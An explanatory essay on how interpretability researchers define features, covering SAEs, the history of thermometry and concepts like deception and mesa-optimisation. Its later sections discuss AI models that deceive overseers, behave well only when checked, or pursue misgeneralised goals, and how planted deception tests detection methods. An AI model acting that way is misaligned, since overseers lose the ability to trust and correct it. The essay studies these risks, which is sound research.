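Some SAE designers define only a fault. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to reduce absorption, in which a latent for words starting with S stays off for "snake" because a more specific latent has taken over. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the activations as well as they can without the rest:

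loss = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over several values of m that the designer chooses, up to the size of the full dictionary.

The "snake" example shows why this helps. The activation vector for "snake" is s + n, where s stands for starting with S and n for the snake itself. Suppose the S latent comes first and the designer chooses sizes of one and two. If the S latent stays off for "snake", the first reconstruction is zero and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by about 0.59α, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so it lowers the total loss only if α is above about 1.7.

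A drawback of this fix is that the first latent must now reconstruct both "sun" and "snake" as closely as possible, which shifts its direction away from s and towards n. If one S word in a hundred is "snake", the direction that minimises the first reconstruction error is less than one degree from s. If half of them are, it is about 32 degrees from s. The design should therefore work best where the general property is much more common than any specific one.

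The Matryoshka SAE's nested training may explain why it did so well on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's hierarchical data. The first letters of words provided an example in which everyone could agree that an SAE had gone wrong, so designing the Matryoshka SAE didn't require a general definition of a feature.

Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown number of concepts. Joshi and colleagues explain that if the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, apart from their order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together, so someone still has to find or write texts in which only one changes.

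### Comparing the results

Work that began without a definition has scaled much faster and had more practical use than work that began from one. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs reached models with billions of parameters in mid-2024, less than a year after the study of a one-layer transformer. Parameter decomposition took 15 months to go from toy networks to a model with 67 million parameters, and 20 months to reach 8 billion. Auditors have also used SAEs and natural language autoencoders to find leads about commercial models, whereas the best-documented practical use of parameter decomposition is an edit to emoticons.

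Much of that gap probably has other causes. Several of the richest AI companies backed research on SAEs, which also built on decades of work on sparse coding. Five people wrote the first paper on parameter decomposition. Parameter decomposition is also a harder problem, because an SAE can treat one layer in isolation, while a decomposition of the weights has to preserve the behaviour of the whole model.

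The definitions were better at exposing failure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues could prove that unrestricted causal abstraction is empty because it had a precise definition. Bushnaq and colleagues could measure how badly their components violated their own requirement, and they published the results with the method. Researchers noticed feature splitting in 2023 but, without an agreed definition of a feature, could still disagree years later about whether it was a fault.

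None of the definitions was enough to determine the answer by itself, though. The answer still depended on a further choice, as it depends on α and dictionary size for an ordinary SAE.

| Approach | What a researcher still has to choose |
| --- | --- |
| Shortest description | What to describe, and in which code |
| Parameter decomposition | A measure of simplicity, and how hard to search for harmful combinations |
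| Causal abstraction | Which algorithms to test, and how flexible the map may be |
| Matryoshka SAE | The sizes of the nested dictionaries |

The evidence gives only modest support to the idea that the lack of a definition was holding the field back. These programmes also owe a good deal to work done without one. Braun and colleagues designed their definition partly to rule out feature splitting, and Matryoshka SAEs were developed because people had trained ordinary SAEs and found that they missed words they should have detected. Someone defining a feature in 2020 would have had little reason to guard against either fault.

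## When a concept must be settled before the work goes on

Researchers improved their definitions of a feature by running into faults such as splitting and absorption, which might suggest that nobody ever has to settle a concept in advance. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started from the opposite view in older work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. They spent years on the field's basic concepts because they thought that even large improvements to existing systems would leave advanced AI too opaque to align.

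Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, called the aim of this work "deconfusion", which roughly means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, a child who learns that 8 plus infinity is still infinity might subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in the same way, but later mathematicians worked out concepts that now help ordinary students avoid such mistakes.

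Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming" were still in the earlier state. For example, AlphaGo reasons only about a Go board, which seems to be one reason not to worry about it taking over the world. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world involves. It can't require correct physics, since ancient people reasoned well without it. It is also unclear why a hunter-gatherer's ideas about forest spirits should count as a picture of the world when a model of a chessboard doesn't.

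The argument for settling such concepts early assumes that people can probably build very capable AI without them. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding of the process, and humans ended up with goals that only roughly track genetic fitness, which is why they use birth control. Soares feared that training would similarly produce powerful systems with goals their developers hadn't intended. AI development doesn't have to wait until the concepts are ready, and a mistake with a powerful enough system might leave no chance to revise them.

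The usual reply is that people refine concepts by using them. Soares's own historical example partly supports this. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following intuitions that filled hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few equations. Soares concludes that a field builds quickly only once someone has made its intuitions precise. That may be right, but Maxwell had intuitions to make precise because Faraday had gone ahead without precise concepts. Soares also admitted that MIRI had mostly abstract arguments to support its claims to have reduced confusion, so outsiders had little way to check them.

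### How thermometers corrected the concept of temperature

The philosopher Hasok Chang gives a detailed example of the reply in *Inventing Temperature*. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every thermometer maker kept a private standard. To put numbers on a scale, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's course slides on *Inventing Temperature* list some early proposals, including melting butter, the greatest heat of summer and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. But checking whether a cellar stays at one temperature seems to require a thermometer that already works.

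People got out of this circle by starting with touch. They built thermoscopes, unnumbered tubes in which a fluid rises as it warms, and trusted them because the fluid mostly rose when things felt hotter. Then they used them to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. A thermoscope shows that the water is equally warm throughout. With these instruments, people could look for fixed points steady enough to support a numbered scale.

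The boiling point of water turned out to be less steady than people had hoped. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, then heated it to 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. As Granados Mateo explains in *How Scientists Made Temperature Measurable*, experimenters had to learn which pressures and vessels gave a stable temperature, and steam proved more reliable than the water itself.

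Even thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol one reads 44°C and a water one reads 26°C. Deciding which is right requires knowing which fluid expands evenly with temperature, and finding that out requires a correct thermometer.

De Luc tried to solve this by mixing equal amounts of melting ice water and boiling water, which should give a temperature halfway between them. On a scale from 0 to 80, both thermometers should have read 40, but the mercury one read 38.6 and the alcohol one read 33.7. This favoured mercury, but only if each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, so the test couldn't persuade anyone who shared his theory.

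In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type should agree. In the measurements reproduced in NYU's slides on this part of the book, when an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury thermometers read 360.5°C or 354°C depending on the kind of glass. Air thermometers with different densities of air stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. Mercury had failed a test that supporters of any theory could accept, though Regnault hadn't proved that air was correct.

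William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, revised the definition, and worked with James Joule to connect it to real gas thermometers. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Each generation uses an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then show what was wrong with the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* says more generally that scientists can't settle what a quantity is without settling how to measure it, or the reverse, so they have to improve both answers together.

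### Where the likeness to features fails

SAEs are somewhat like early thermometers. Researchers built SAEs on a rough idea of a feature, and the results exposed faults in that idea. But people who studied temperature had several advantages.

People can feel hot and cold, and they mostly agree about which of two things is hotter, but nobody can sense what a network represents. The nearest equivalent is a person reading the texts that activate a latent or neuron and deciding what they have in common. The same person gave two different answers for the cat and car neuron, six years apart.

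Regnault could assume that a body has only one temperature at a time. His test of thermometers depends on this, because otherwise two thermometers could disagree and both be right. But a network may have several good decompositions, as in Bushnaq's example of a model that uses both animals and their attributes. So when two SAEs disagree, one may be wrong, or they may have divided the same thing in different ways.

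Regnault was also lucky that the test had a clear result. According to the NYU slides, every type of thermometer might have failed, or several types might have passed while disagreeing. Both problems arise with features. SAEs can fail, since those trained with different random seeds share fewer than half of their latents in some tests. Neurons pass trivially, because everyone who opens the same model finds the same neurons, but that doesn't make them the variables of the model's algorithm.

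Temperature became part of a theory that predicted the behavior of gases and engines, and unrelated instruments could agree on its value. According to NYU's slides, Claude Pouillet used an electrical method in 1837 to find that mercury froze at −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. The closest parallel in interpretability is the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers found the same curve using probes, latents and interventions. But that is one variable in one model, and no theory yet predicts what researchers should find in the next model.

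### Four questions to ask about a claim

Work can go on with an unsettled concept, as the history of temperature shows, but the claims made in the meantime may not all be reliable. Whether a concept must be settled first depends on what someone wants to claim with it.

Researchers can leave the dispute over definitions for later if the choice of definition doesn't affect whether the claim is true. In the network that sorts eggs and cubes, the number of features in the layer depends on the definition, but the effect of pushing its activations along the colour direction does not. However, this check covers only the definitions people have thought of, and in 2022 few researchers would have included curved features.

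It also matters whether there is a test that doesn't use the concept. De Luc's mixtures couldn't settle the argument with Dalton because the test assumed part of what was in dispute. Regnault's test avoided this problem, and so did the one available to the teams that searched for a planted objective. Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task is informative about other situations only if the method has found structure that carries over to them. This is a good reason to limit the claim to situations like the ones tested, where the test still works.

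Researchers can learn by using a concept only if someone survives the mistakes and can fix them, so it also matters how much harm an error would do and how soon anyone would notice. A bad thermometer does little harm if someone has another to compare it with. Faults in SAEs took years to come to light, but they mostly wasted researchers' time. Soares was worried about errors that appear only after a powerful system is pursuing the wrong goal, when correcting the concept may no longer help.

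Claims that something is absent, or that a list is complete, need special care because widening a definition can overturn them, though it can't overturn a finding that something exists. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, one of which is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Someone with only scales could truthfully report finding no magnetism, but shouldn't conclude that there was none.

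### Three claims about a model

Here is how three typical claims fare.

| Claim | Do definitions change the verdict? | Is there a test without the concept? | When would an error show? | Does it claim absence or completeness? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning up a certain latent changes how often a model refuses requests | No | Yes, count the refusals | On the next set of prompts | No |
| Most neurons have one job | Yes | Not for the count itself | Perhaps never | Yes, because it rules out a second job |
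| A model has no representation of deceiving its overseers | Yes | Only for planted cases | Possibly after it has done harm | Yes |

Researchers can test the claim about refusals without deciding whether the latent is a feature, by steering with it and counting how often the model refuses. They should also try random directions of the same length, since any large disturbance might change the count. People may disagree about whether a half-answer is a refusal, but they can settle that by reading the answers.

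A steering vector can mix several concepts, as Joshi and colleagues note, so this result doesn't establish that the latent is how the model represents refusal. Such results are easy to overstate. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. They judged the claims by common verbs such as "encodes", so the finding is about wording and doesn't mean that half the results are wrong.

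The claim about neurons depends on counting their jobs, so whoever makes it has to decide when two jobs are the same. The "John" neuron has one job if we count by what it writes, and arguably two if we count by the texts that activate it. Better experiments can reveal more about each neuron without settling which way to count, and a wrong count would cause no visible failure. Saying that a neuron has only one job means that no other job turned up in the texts searched, so the count also depends on the choice of texts.

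A researcher can settle this alone by stating a rule for counting a neuron's jobs and reporting the result under that rule, as Tigges and colleagues did with their modes. The field has to agree on a rule only when people compare results or repeat a claim about "most neurons" without stating the rule behind it.

The claim that a model is not deceptive depends on two unsettled concepts, deception and intention. Williams and colleagues explain that on a standard philosophical view, to deceive someone is to cause a false belief *intentionally*. Whether AI systems have intentions is controversial. If they don't, the claim is true of every model and gives no reassurance to the people overseeing them. One could instead call a model deceptive whenever it persistently misleads people, but then inspecting its internals can't settle whether it is deceptive, because they aren't part of that definition.

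A looser internal definition, such as "a mechanism that conceals information", is too broad. Williams and colleagues imagine three such mechanisms. One hides dangerous capabilities from regulators, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third declines to diagnose chest pain and tells the user to get emergency care. A search for concealment would flag all three, though only the first clearly deceives an overseer.

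Researchers also need to know what form a representation could take. Early studies trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and one described the result as extracting a model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless the model uses it. Later experimenters responded with better datasets and interventions, so the conceptual criticism improved the tests. But Herrmann and Levinstein now think that a representation can be more or less belief-like. If so, concluding that a model has no such representation requires a threshold for what counts as one, as well as a search method.

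Planting deception in test models helps, because researchers can measure how often a method finds it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains some deceptive mechanism, and a method finds such mechanisms 15% of the time, with no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to

0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

A method that succeeded 90% of the time would bring it down to about 1.1%. Both figures assume that the real mechanism would be as easy to find as the planted ones. To justify that assumption, researchers have to say which kinds of mechanism the claim covers and plant a fair range of them. A false reassurance could also go unnoticed for a long time, since a deceptive model might behave well whenever anyone checks. The case for settling concepts first is therefore much stronger here than for refusals. Until researchers can settle the concepts, they can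 report what they searched for, where they looked and how often the method works on planted cases.

### Optimisation

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) tried to settle one of the concepts that Soares had found confusing. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The person who designed a bottle cap is an optimiser, but the cap isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without any such search. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser.

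They wanted the concept because such a network might skilfully pursue an objective that just happened to coincide with the intended one during training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door.

The definition soon met objections. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that it excludes humans, although Hubinger and colleagues used humans as their main example of optimisers produced by evolution. People rarely search through many options, and they probably don't have an explicit objective. A follow-up, *Malign generalization without internal search*, describes a lunar lander that follows a few fixed rules, such as firing certain thrusters when there is red ground to the left. If landing pads were always red in training, the lander would descend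 competently into a red crater. It fails in the way Hubinger and colleagues feared, but does no searching. One reply was that this is still optimisation, with an objective that varies with the situation. Another was that a system would need real search to become capable enough to be dangerous.

The rival definitions classify the lander differently, but everyone can accept that it goes to the wrong place. A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* pointed out that the argument that there is a risk doesn't depend on the definition, but solutions often do. For example, a plan to find a network's objective in its weights and check it can work only if the weights contain an objective. Another commenter imagined a prisoner who spends one hour a day planning an escape and the rest reading and socialising. Overall, the prisoner is a poor fit for "optimiser", but a prison architect should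 still worry about the hour spent planning.

A claim that an agent seeks red things can be tested in minutes with a blue door, without a settled definition, but a claim that a large model contains no mesa-optimiser requires a settled definition of "mesa-optimiser". Hubinger and colleagues' definition can't yet support such a claim, because they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, from the same work, adds that without a precise definition it is hard to tell whether a given model qualifies.

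Experiments can correct the concept of optimisation much as they can correct the concept of a feature. Small examples like the lander quickly show when a definition is bad, and researchers can build some networks that search and others that don't, then test whether their methods can tell them apart. Checking that the result applies to a large model is much slower, because it requires interpretability tools whose own concepts are unsettled.

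### Values

"Values" can mean what a model pursues, which brings back the difficulties with optimisation, or what people want it to pursue. Behaviour alone cannot identify values in either sense, because it fits too many objectives unless one adds assumptions about which are plausible. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the one that a perfect method for inferring goals from actions would recover, but they note that even a bottle cap has such an objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

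Attempts to measure well-being suggest how far experiment can help settle a concept. Psychologists test a questionnaire partly by checking that it agrees with other measures of the same thing, much as Regnault compared thermometers. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects to measure on a single scale, and the right measure depends on people's goals and values. Whether a measure of well-being is valid also depends partly on ethical considerations. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* compares temperature with quality of life and concludes that only the meaning of temperature can be standardised.

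Suppose two questionnaires rank the same patients differently because one gives more weight to independence and the other to freedom from pain. Regnault could reject mercury thermometers because a body has only one temperature, but both questionnaires may be working perfectly. An experiment can show that patients answer inconsistently or later regret a choice, but it can't determine how much weight independence should get relative to freedom from pain.

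Experiments will therefore correct a mistaken idea of values more slowly than a mistaken idea of a feature, and they won't resolve some disagreements about values at all. Researchers can use a second SAE to identify an unstable latent soon after training, whereas people may need years to find out that they asked for the wrong thing. Developers can test whether a model follows a particular written rule without a theory of values, but they need one to claim that the model shares human values, and waiting for experiments to supply it would be a mistake. Developers who act on a provisional account of values have a strong reason to make sure people can change it later.
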